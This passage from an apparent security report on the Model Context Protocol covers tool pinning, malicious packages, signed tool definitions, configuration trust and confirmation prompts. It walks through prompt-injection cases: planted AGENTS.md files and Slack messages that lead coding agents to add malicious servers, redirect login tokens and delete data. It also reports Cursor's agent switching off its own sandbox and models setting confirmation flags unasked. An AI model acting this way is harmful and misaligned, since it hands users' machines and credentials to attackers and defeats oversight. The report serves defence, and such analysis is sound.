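So exact pinning of local code works, but pinned code gets old. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The security company Glow found four serious flaws in archived reference servers for MCP that developers still install. Through one of them, text hidden in a web page could lead the agent to start any program on the machine. The maintainers archived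 the server in May 2025 and won't fix it. That server would remain dangerous even if its pin matched at every reload. Somebody therefore has to check pinned servers for newly discovered flaws. James Lagermann, who found the drift at Corelight, does a nightly review of the servers he maintains.

### Harmful changes outside demonstrations

Check Point demonstrated MCPoison but did not report that anyone had used it in an attack. The best-known case of actual harm is the npm package `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that the company had never published its server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025),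 an entry in a public database of software flaws, also records that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were affected but said this was a guess. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also wrote that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes harmful, but according to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded this package on 15 September and released the harmful version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. If these dates are right, the 15 harmless versions were all released within about two days. Many victims probably installed the harmful version first and never approved a harmless one.

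The case is still useful for comparing kinds of approval. Approval by name would have failed, because the package shared its name with Postmark's genuine server. Anyone who checked the publisher against Postmark's documentation would have rejected the package at the start, but a user who had already accepted this publisher would have received the new release without warning. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code in place for as long as the pin lasted. Pinning the tool definitions would almost certainly not have blocked the change, because Koi found that only the one line had changed. The model couldn't have noticed either, since the server added the hidden recipient after receiving the call.

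Later cases are clearer examples of a harmful change to an existing package. OSV's *MAL-2026-3448* (2026) records that in May 2026 a credential-stealing worm got into several releases of the package `@squawk/mcp` and used the stolen credentials to spread to every other package it could reach. OSV's *MAL-2026-13938* (2026) lists version 1.57.1 of `@kolbo/mcp`, whose hidden code ran when a host such as Cursor used the server. Hosts are exposed in the same way. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that someone used a compromised npm token to publish a new version of the coding assistant Cline that installed a second agent on developers' machines without their consent. The version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

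So harmful changes after approval have happened outside demonstrations, at least for users who had installed an earlier release and then updated. All these cases involved a package's code, and none was the kind of rug pull that researchers discuss most, in which an operator rewrites a tool definition after users have approved it. Attackers may rarely bother with definitions when they can run code directly, or such rewrites may go unnoticed because nobody is keeping old definitions to compare.

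Malicious servers probably reach users more often by being malicious from the start than through rug pulls. The security company OX examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 82% of the malicious MCP servers OX found were already malicious in the first version OX observed. Pinning doesn't help with these servers because the pinned version is already malicious, so it matters more to examine a server before first approving it.

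### Signed definitions in ETDI

A fingerprint shows a host that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed as an extension to MCP, adds a digital signature. The tool's provider signs the definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed text includes the description, the schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new version with a new signature. In a variant based on OAuth, the host trusts a login service to vouch for the provider with a signed token.

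The host compares each definition with the one the user last approved:

| What the host receives | What the host does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects it |
| A tool that the user has never approved | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Accepts it |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs possible tampering and asks again |
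| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to a local policy |

The row for older versions has a weakness. In the published pseudocode, the check continues after the warning to its last step, which stores the older definition as the approved one. The code is only a simplified sketch, but a developer who copied it literally would let an operator restore an old version without a prompt, and later checks would compare against that version.

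The paper's example of a rug pull shows a more basic problem. A user approves a wallpaper tool. Its provider then changes the server's code so that it searches the user's documents and uploads some of them, but still labels the tool version 1.0. ETDI requires a new version for such a change, but a dishonest provider can leave the signed definition as it is. The definition may also include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of its inputs and outputs. The hash can be used to detect a change to the contract, but the provider can change what the code does without changing the contract.

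Bhatt and colleagues support ETDI with a reasoned security analysis and a link to a prototype. They did not measure how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or how users react to repeated requests for approval, although they list delay and user experience among the challenges. A standard test would have been hard to find, since Acharya and Gupta compared three benchmarks of attacks on MCP and found that none fully covers changes after approval, restored old versions or gradual expansion.

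### Objections to signing and pinning

A signature proves who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tool is safe. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed version 1.0.16 as validly as version 1.0.15.

Signatures are more useful against outsiders. The attacker in the Cline case had a token for publishing packages, which does not give control of the project's release process. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs advised users to look for a package's attestations (signed statements about its origin) and to notice if they suddenly disappear. A host that required attestations would have refused an unsigned release from a project that normally signs. But an attacker who gains control of the release process or signing key can produce valid signatures.

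Signatures on old versions remain valid, so anyone who can make the server offer an old definition can bring back its flaws and still pass the signature check. The host can prevent this by recording the highest version the user has approved and rejecting anything lower. But operators sometimes return to an earlier release for good reasons, such as a serious bug in the new one, and the tool is then unavailable until somebody accepts the older version. That interruption seems acceptable for a tool that can delete tickets, but perhaps not for one that only searches them.

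A rollback can also change the meaning of a call the model has already written. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* shows that a host can hold such a call while the server's tools change. Suppose the model asks version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server for a new repository and relies on the private default. If the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3.0 before the call arrives, the server creates a public repository. A comparison at the last reload doesn't prevent this. In the study's tests, setting the `private` argument explicitly was enough, because both versions then did the same thing. The web shop's assistant could likewise set `visibility` in every comment.

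The most practical objection to a strict pin is that it flags every change, and most changes are harmless. But reviewing them is hardly a burden. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days, while 11.9% changed something in their entry. At those rates, a team with ten servers would have to review about one new description every three months, or roughly one changed entry a month.

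But these figures probably understate the work. A registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and the registry doesn't contain the much longer tool definitions, which Liu and colleagues found to change often. The most active 5% of servers in the registry also accounted for 61% of all changes, so a team that depends on one of them could get most of its alarms from that server. If the alarms are nearly always false, people may start to accept them without reading. The host can raise fewer alarms by ignoring differences that don't matter, but then somebody has to decide which differences merit a prompt.

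### Pinning at a gateway

An organization can pin tools once for all its users by putting a gateway between their hosts and the tool servers. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, describes several such products. Some route calls and combine many servers behind one connection. Another, MCP Guardian, also enforces approval workflows. The survey also covers MCP-Scan, which checks a host's configuration and pinned tools before the agent runs.

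If the web shop's company used a gateway that pins definitions, an administrator would connect it to the tracker and approve the tools. The gateway would store the approved definitions and their fingerprints, and provide the tool lists to the developers' hosts. Whenever it fetched a new list from the tracker, it would compare the new fingerprints with the stored ones. If `add_comment` had changed, the gateway would hold back the new definition, block calls to the tool and notify the administrator. Once the administrator accepted the change, every host would get the new definition. OpenAI's frozen snapshots for company workspaces work similarly, but only for ChatGPT.

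This spares each developer from judging the same change separately. It also protects hosts that have no pinning of their own, which is probably most hosts, judging by the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli examined. But a wrong decision by the administrator affects everyone at once. The gateway also needs access to many services, which makes it attractive to attackers. It has to obtain its own token for each service, because the rule against token passthrough applies to it too.

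A gateway can only check what passes through it. The host starts `orders-db` on the laptop and exchanges messages with it directly, so the company would have to move that server behind the gateway or control which packages developers can install. Koi sells a gateway for controlling installations, which blocks known malicious packages and requires approval for those that handle email or databases. When a server is remote, a gateway can check its definitions, calls and results but not its code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found that 67% of the MCP servers in its analysis ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where nobody else could verify the code.

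A central team with hundreds of servers will probably miss most description changes if it re-examines only the servers that have changed most often in the past. In Bharti's test on the registry's descriptions, re-examining the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the servers that had just arrived. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes, and regularly checking the whole catalogue for new arrivals and anything the hash check missed.

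## Who is allowed to change the configuration

A pin can reveal that an entry in the web shop's project file has changed, but whether to accept the change depends partly on who made it. An entry can start a program or redirect a token, so anyone who can edit an agent's configuration can in effect install software on every colleague's laptop and decide where the passwords stored there go. Few companies would give every developer that power, so a company should grant the right to edit the configuration separately from the right to edit code or use the agent.

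### Five possible authors

| Author | How the change arrives | Whom it affects | Who usually checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user edits a file or clicks an installation link | The user | The user |
| An administrator | The company distributes settings to its machines | Everyone in the company | Other administrators, if anyone |
| A shared repository | The developer fetches or opens a project | Everyone who opens the project | Code reviewers, then the user at a trust prompt |
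| An installed package | A script writes a file during installation or a build | Everyone who installs the package | Usually nobody |
| The agent | The agent writes a file while working on a task | The user, sometimes in every later session | The user, if the host asks |

Users have the clearest claim to edit their own configuration, because the programs that the configuration starts run under their accounts. But a user may install an entry that somebody else wrote just by clicking a link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule for this case, which MCP adopted. A host that offers one-click installation must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a harmful command, especially one that looks legitimate.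 The rule covers only one-click installation, so it doesn't apply to entries that arrive with a project's code or that the agent writes itself.

An installed package can change an agent's configuration, which is easy to overlook. Researchers at NVIDIA showed how a compromised code library could write an instruction file for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Instruction files, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, tell a coding agent how to work on a project. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026), which dates the research to 20 April 2026, reports that these files load before the agent starts work and that the agent trusts them for the whole session. The file in the demonstration contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and to leave this out of the agent's summary of the changes.

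OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk because a compromised package is already dangerous. That is a fair assessment of the installation itself, but the file can stay on disk after the developer removes the package, and the agent that later reads it may have credentials that the package never had.

An agent that follows an instruction file may edit the configuration, even though the file itself isn't strictly configuration because it doesn't define servers or permissions.

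### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that MCP itself has a critical flaw because its official development kits pass the command in a local server's entry to the operating system without checking it. If the command starts something other than a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. The kits do this in every supported programming language, so OX argues that every developer who builds on them inherits the flaw.

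OX ran commands on six live services and listed flaws in ten products, three of which already had fixes. It also cited more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. The six live services are much better evidence of exposure than the downloads, which are weak evidence because a program can include the kit without ever accepting a command from an outsider.

Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, could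 not be expected to find and fix the problem separately. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation the previous December, so the decision was probably no longer Anthropic's alone by then.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports Anthropic's view. The kits do not try to protect the host and a local server from each other, because the server can run any code once it has started. Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security company ARMO, objects in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that OX's definition would also make Git, npm and Docker vulnerable. The notebook software Jupyter has started programs named in JSON files since about 2015, and nobody has called that a critical flaw. Hirschberg accepts that the flaws in individual products are real. In his view, a program that runs commands from a settings file is working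 as intended, and the flaw arises when text from outside a trust boundary reaches that file.

Given this distinction, we can test Anthropic's reply by asking whether the person who supplies the command is already allowed to run programs on that machine. The web shop's developer is allowed to do so on their own laptop. They could have typed the `orders-db` command into a terminal, so adding it to the configuration gives them no new power.

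The reply that the user permitted the change fails for hosted services, where the user doesn't own the machine and could be an attacker. OX Security found that the website of Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered customers only remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted local ones. A customer could therefore run commands on Letta's machines. OX also found more than 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool designed for local use. Anyone on the internet could change their server settings without logging in.

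The trust boundary also fails when the agent edits the configuration file without a real decision by the user. The code editor Windsurf let its agent change the list of tool servers without showing the user what would change, and then ran the new command immediately. OX says this attack requires no user interaction, although in its example the victim first visits a website and copies a prompt from it.

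Anthropic was right about a developer's own machine, but its reply relied on a permission step that the kits don't provide and some products lacked. OX proposed, among other things, a setting that developers would have to switch on before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. This would have warned people building hosted services, with little inconvenience to anyone else, though it would not have stopped a careless developer.

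### Configuration that arrives with a project

Developers often open a project to check whether it is safe, for example when reviewing a stranger's proposed change. If the host starts the servers in the project's `.mcp.json` as soon as the project opens, the stranger's program runs before the developer has read anything, and answering "no" to a later trust prompt can't undo that.

Check Point found three flaws in Claude Code, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. A setting in a project's `.claude/settings.json` ran a command as soon as the agent opened the project, and an entry in `.mcp.json` could start a malicious server without a visible warning. The third flaw could route the developer's session through an attacker's server and expose login credentials. Anthropic has fixed all three.

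The host must not act on a project's settings until the user has decided to trust the project. This applies to server entries, start-up commands and the address where the host sends model requests. Those requests carry the user's login token, so even one sent before that decision could expose the token. The host must also ignore the project's permission rules until then, because otherwise the project could approve its own servers.

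The same caution applies to programs that the host runs in the background. Coding assistants often call Git to gather information about a folder, and Git's settings can name other programs to run. The security company Manifold, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack your machine*, found that a folder received as a zip file or through a shared drive can contain such settings. An ordinary download through Git does not include them. Manifold advises developers of assistants to override these settings in every background call.

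Trust prompts also differ in how much they cover and how long the answer lasts. Hirschberg compared several kinds of settings that can run commands:

| Settings | What must happen before a command runs | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| `.envrc`, used by the tool direnv to set up a folder's environment | The user approves the exact content, and again after any edit | Strong |
| `tasks.json` in Visual Studio Code | The user trusts the folder once | Medium |
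| Local MCP servers in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The user approves each server and restarts the host | Medium |
| Installation scripts in npm packages | Nothing, unless the user has switched scripts off | Weak |
| `initializeCommand` in development containers | Nothing | None |

The rating for MCP servers holds only if the host enforces both steps. Windsurf ran the new entry without a restart, and before the MCPoison fix, Cursor's approval stayed valid after the command changed.

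When a user trusts a folder, that decision can cover everything in it, including files added later. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, found that a file in a project could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into several coding assistants. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had already trusted the project. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, replied that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone clicks "Trust". A host could avoid this all-or-nothing choice by letting the agent read and edit a project's code while keeping the project's servers off.

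Project settings files now trigger Claude Code's trust prompt, but ordinary text such as a README does not (The Hacker News, 2026). The prompt therefore does not cover instructions to the agent in such text, even when following them would change its settings.

### When the agent edits its own settings

The developers of these settings formats assumed that a person would review the file before a program acted on it. Hirschberg argues that coding agents break this assumption, because an agent with write access to its own settings file can change it after reading an instruction on a web page or in a ticket.

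A flaw in Cursor called CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) let attackers change the configuration with little access. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* describes an example from the security company Aim, in which Cursor's agent read a message from the chat service Slack through a tool server. The message led the agent to add an entry to the user's global list of servers. Cursor saved the edit before the user could reject it and immediately ran the command in the new entry.

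Aim reported the CurXecute flaw on 7 July 2025 and published it on 1 August, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9. An attacker could exploit it by sending a message, without access to the user's laptop or repository, whereas exploiting MCPoison required write access to one of the two. Tenable lists a severity of 8.5 out of 10 for CurXecute and 7.2 for MCPoison.

In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there. A website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program, but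 a text file does not trigger that prompt.

Forever's researchers then used the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. When they opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it added a server called "project tools" to its own settings, then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), which dates Forever's report to 22 October. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session in any project loaded the attacker's server, and deleting the planted file would not have removed it.

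Claude Code was harder to mislead. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which gave a new address for model requests and described it as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made the change in about half of the tests. It then sent the user's login token with its requests to the researchers' server, and they used the token to take over the account.

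Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. That trust also covers files that any website could add later. This may expose many people. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, about half the customers of Forever, a company that monitors agents, run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers may use agents more heavily than most people.

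Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is doing its job. That argument is a good defence of reading the file, but a weaker defence of what Codex did next. A host can let its agent follow a project's coding rules while preventing it from changing settings that every other project will use.

### Protected settings files

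A host can protect its settings by refusing the agent's edits to them, or by asking the user each time and showing exactly what would change. It must also treat saving a change and applying it as separate steps. If Cursor had held back the edit in CurXecute until the user accepted it, rejecting the edit would have stopped the attack.

The protection has to cover more than the list of servers. An agent can redirect credentials by changing the address for model requests, or weaken later checks by changing its own permission rules. Hirschberg would also deny agents write access to Git's hooks and to Docker's settings folder, because Git and Docker run programs they find there. Instruction files are harder to lock, since developers often want an agent to keep them up to date. A host could let the agent edit them but use the new version only after the user has read it.

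Blocking the agent's file editor from changing the settings file does not help if the agent can change that file with a terminal command. The operating system has to enforce the restriction, for example by making the file read-only for every program the agent starts. Even then, an installation script that the developer runs outside the agent can change any file the developer can write to.

Forever therefore advises users to check their settings for servers and addresses they did not add. Anyone who finds a planted instruction file should also replace the login token. By the time these checks find a change, it may have done harm, but they are the only remedy for a server that is already registered.

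### Administrator allowlists

An administrator can give hosts a list of approved servers and have them refuse any other server, whether a user, a repository, a package or the agent added the entry. A list that omitted the "project tools" server would have blocked it whether or not the model judged the instruction file suspicious.

How well the list works depends on what it checks. A list of names has the same weakness as approval by name. Checking only the program is not much better. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but it permitted `npx`, and OX used `npx`'s arguments to run a different command.

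This is also a problem for one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands in MCP's development kits. So many local servers start with `npx` that the list would almost have to include it, and as Hirschberg remarks, `npx` is meant for running arbitrary packages. OX's better alternative is for the developer or administrator to write complete commands in advance and let users choose only among them. For the web shop, the approved entries would include the database package with an exact version and the tracker's full address.

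An allowlist does not restrict what an approved server does once it has started, and it does not stop an agent from running a program through the terminal, which requires no server entry. It also makes developers wait for an administrator before they can try a new server. Some will look for a way around the allowlist, so it has to be stored where neither the user nor the agent can edit it.

### Which level of settings wins

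Hosts often read settings from several levels, such as the company, the user and the project, and need a rule for which setting applies when they conflict. The Model Context Protocol maintainers leave hardening guides to each host's own documentation, so a team that uses two hosts has to check the order of precedence for each.

A server entry defined at a more personal level can reasonably override a shared one. In Claude Code, for example, a colleague's commit cannot change a server that the developer has defined privately. But an agent that can write to the private level could override the reviewed `orders-db` entry with a different one, and a reviewer who looked only at the project file would see no change. An administrator could prevent this by defining an entry that lower levels cannot override, but this would make local tests harder.

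Permission rules need a different order of precedence. If the company forbids a tool, neither a user nor a project should be able to allow it. A lower level can safely add restrictions, such as asking before every comment on a ticket, but it should not remove any. This still leaves open anything the company's rules don't cover.

The level also determines how far a bad change spreads. An entry added to one project affects only the people who use that project, while the entry in the Forever tests applied to all of the user's projects. A host that allows an agent to edit project settings should still block edits to settings for the whole machine.

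Developers can also publish private settings by accident. According to ETN, Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found a local Claude Code settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials. Keeping secrets outside the settings file prevents this leak, whichever settings level takes precedence.

### Separate accounts and sandboxes

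A company can run the agent under a separate operating system account that can read the settings but not change them, and that has no access to the developer's other files. A sandbox achieves much the same by restricting which files and network addresses a program can reach. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting local servers with minimal access and letting users grant more, such as access to a specific folder. For a hosted service, a separate sandbox for each customer would confine a malicious command to that customer's data.

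The sandbox helps only if the agent can't switch it off. In a test by Forever, a web page led Cursor's agent to request a harmful command, which the user could approve with a single keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor released a fix on 1 October 2026. Only the administrator, or at least an account other than the agent's, should be able to switch a sandbox off.

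Separation is also less convenient, because a coding assistant often needs the developer's tools. Each exception for a tool lets a malicious server reach more. The agent's account also needs the tracker's token and the database password for ordinary work. A server added by an attacker could read both, unless each server runs under its own account with only its own credentials.

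## Whether people are asked, and what asking achieves

An approved server in a well-built sandbox can still delete the wrong ticket if the model sends that request. A confirmation prompt just before the call takes effect lets the user stop it. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but the protocol does not enforce this.

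### Two places to ask

Suppose the tracker offers a `delete_ticket` tool and the model calls it. The host can hold the call and show the developer the tool's name and arguments. If the developer says no, the tracker never receives the call.

The tracker can also ask for itself through elicitation, a question to the user that the host relays. It has no direct connection to the developer's screen, so it answers the call with an unfinished result:

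```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete ticket 88 and its 40 comments?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
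    }
  }
}
```

The host shows the question and then repeats the original call with the user's response. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three responses: accept, decline, and cancel (the user closed the dialog without choosing). The tracker should delete the ticket only if the response is "accept" and the `confirm` field is true. The host must make clear which server is asking. If a server needs a password or another secret, it must send the user to a web page instead of using a form, so the secret doesn't pass through the host.

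Elicitation works only with hosts that support it. A host now declares its support in every request, whereas under the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol it did so once, when it connected. The tracker can therefore check for support before it asks the user, but the declaration doesn't show whether the host has already asked.

A host can apply one confirmation rule to every server, even a carelessly written one. A server that requests confirmation itself, through elicitation, has more information about the consequences, such as the 40 comments that would be deleted along with a ticket. But a malicious server would not send the request, so elicitation protects users only from a model that is mistaken or misled.

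### Failing open and failing closed

If the host can't relay the question, the server can either carry out the action anyway (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). MCP requires servers to handle this case but doesn't specify which to do.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server in the official registry. Its tool for deleting an entire database asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but goes ahead if the host doesn't support it. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such questions nor ask before tool calls, so a user who connects this server to either host isn't asked at all. The developers of another server, for the mapping program QGIS, turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

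Other servers refuse to act until the call contains an argument such as `confirm=true`. This may make a model reconsider, but it doesn't show that a person agreed, because the model writes the arguments and can set the flag without consulting anyone. In tests by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set it in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. If the server instead issues a code that the model must send back, the model can also do this without consulting anyone.

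### How servers protect destructive tools

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program searched the code for candidates, and two language models classified 366 of them, with a third deciding the cases where they differed. The models labelled 269 as destructive.

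The search program was not very good at finding these tools. In 40 repositories that the team listed in full, it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. The team used this check to correct its estimates for all destructive tools:

| Strongest protection on the server's side | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| An annotation that marks the tool as destructive | 20% |
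| A flag or code that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Elicitation that fails open | 0.2% |
| A person's answer, with refusal if there is none | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. The split between the first two rows is much less certain, since the interval for "none" alone runs from 43% to 88%. Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models' classification of the type of protection for 58. They counted fewer actions as destructive than the models did, judging a few to be reversible or harmless.

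Even servers that use elicitation often don't require an answer. Yao and colleagues found, in 19 repositories, 168 destructive tools that ask the user by default. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a flag from the model instead, 30 go ahead anyway, and 38 refuse.

### How many hosts ask

The team also examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were development kits for building hosts. AI coding agents traced what happens to an ordinary tool call under default settings, and a second agent repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and got the same results.

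Seven hosts ask before ordinary calls, including Visual Studio Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. OpenAI's Codex CLI decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. The other 32 have no approval step by default. For 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host either asked anyway or never asked. (Visual Studio Code does skip the prompt for tools marked as read-only.)

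The figure of 32 hosts without an approval step overstates the problem because it includes all 16 development kits. Their makers leave approval to the developers who build on the kits, and 12 of the kits offer an approval option or a place to add one. The count for applications, 16 of 25, is a better guide to what users encounter. Only six of the 32 hosts show elicitation questions by default, so a server that fails open will run unapproved on the other 26.

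Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked at far more software in less detail. They used language models to classify 1,723 client applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. 77.2% let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, and under this control an enabled tool runs without further approval. The remaining 20.0% had neither control. The study did not examine what happens when an enabled tool changes.

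They recorded whether the code contains an approval step, not whether that step is on by default. Nearly a third of their sample is testing tools and infrastructure, where asking for approval may make little sense. Still, their result is close to that of Yao and colleagues, who found a rule-based approval step on by default in 8 of 25 applications (32%).

### What happened in live runs

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues connected several hosts to a harmless test server that could delete notes from a list in memory, and asked each host to delete one note. The coding assistant opencode and four development kits did so without asking the user. When the server required a flag, the model set it. Codex CLI and another coding assistant, Crush, showed a dialog first, and canceling it stopped the call. When Codex CLI ran without a user present, it refused the call.

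The team then tested what happens when outside text misleads the model. The user asked for one note to be deleted, but the list of notes that the server returned also contained an instruction to delete a different one. Five low-cost models each ran 80 times in each of three conditions, spread over the four development kits. The table shows how often the unwanted deletion went through:

| Model | No flag required | Flag required, not named in the instruction | Flag required and named | Total of 240 |
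|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs, excluding DeepSeek, which never attempted it. Without a flag, all 180 attempts succeeded. The flag stopped 42 of 169 attempts when the malicious instruction didn't mention the flag, and only 3 of 175 when it did.

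These rates would probably be lower for the strongest current models, since the newest Claude models rarely obeyed poisoned definitions in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. But the runs confirm that on these hosts only the model's judgment can prevent the deletion.

### Which change would help most

Whether a person is asked depends on both the server and the host. Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications, weighting the tools to represent those the search program could find. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call runs without any approval. The host prompts a person in 31.9%, and the server does so in 2.9%, through elicitation or another route such as a web page. In most of the rest, Qwen Code's model decides. Including the development kits raises the unapproved share to 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source applications to the original 25 instead lowers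 it to 47.5%, although the team had to rely on documentation for those seven.

The team then calculated what would happen if one side behaved differently:

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools for which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
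| Every host asks unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

(All figures are shares of tool and application pairs.)

Relaying elicitation would achieve little because so few tools use it. If every tool failed closed, no call would run without approval, but most would not run at all. Some would fail even after the user had approved them through the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval. The server would have to trust that declaration, but it already trusts the host to relay a user's answer accurately.

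The third row is the most promising. "Marked safe" means that an annotation describes the tool as read-only or non-destructive, so the host would ask about every tool whose author left out the annotations. The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool has a wrong annotation. Adding the tools that the search program missed would raise this to at least 10.6% across all hosts. The calculation also assumes that servers are honest, since a malicious server could mark its tools as safe.

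Its drawback is that users would be prompted for 82.6% of pairs involving harmless tools, up from 32.5% now. These figures cover only the harmless tools that the search program had flagged as destructive. Yao and colleagues did not calculate the increase for ordinary search and lookup tools, many of which also lack annotations.

All these results concern tool calls under default settings, not reloads. A host that asks before every call lets the user stop a changed tool when the model calls it, but doesn't keep a poisoned definition from reaching the model. The study measured whether a host or server asks, not whether the user reads the question.

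### How closely people look

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. The problem predates AI agents, and Yao and colleagues cite a 2013 field study of browser security warnings in discussing the drawbacks of extra prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on warnings and permission requests, which found that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it and that they pay less attention as warnings repeat.

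Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach.

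A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

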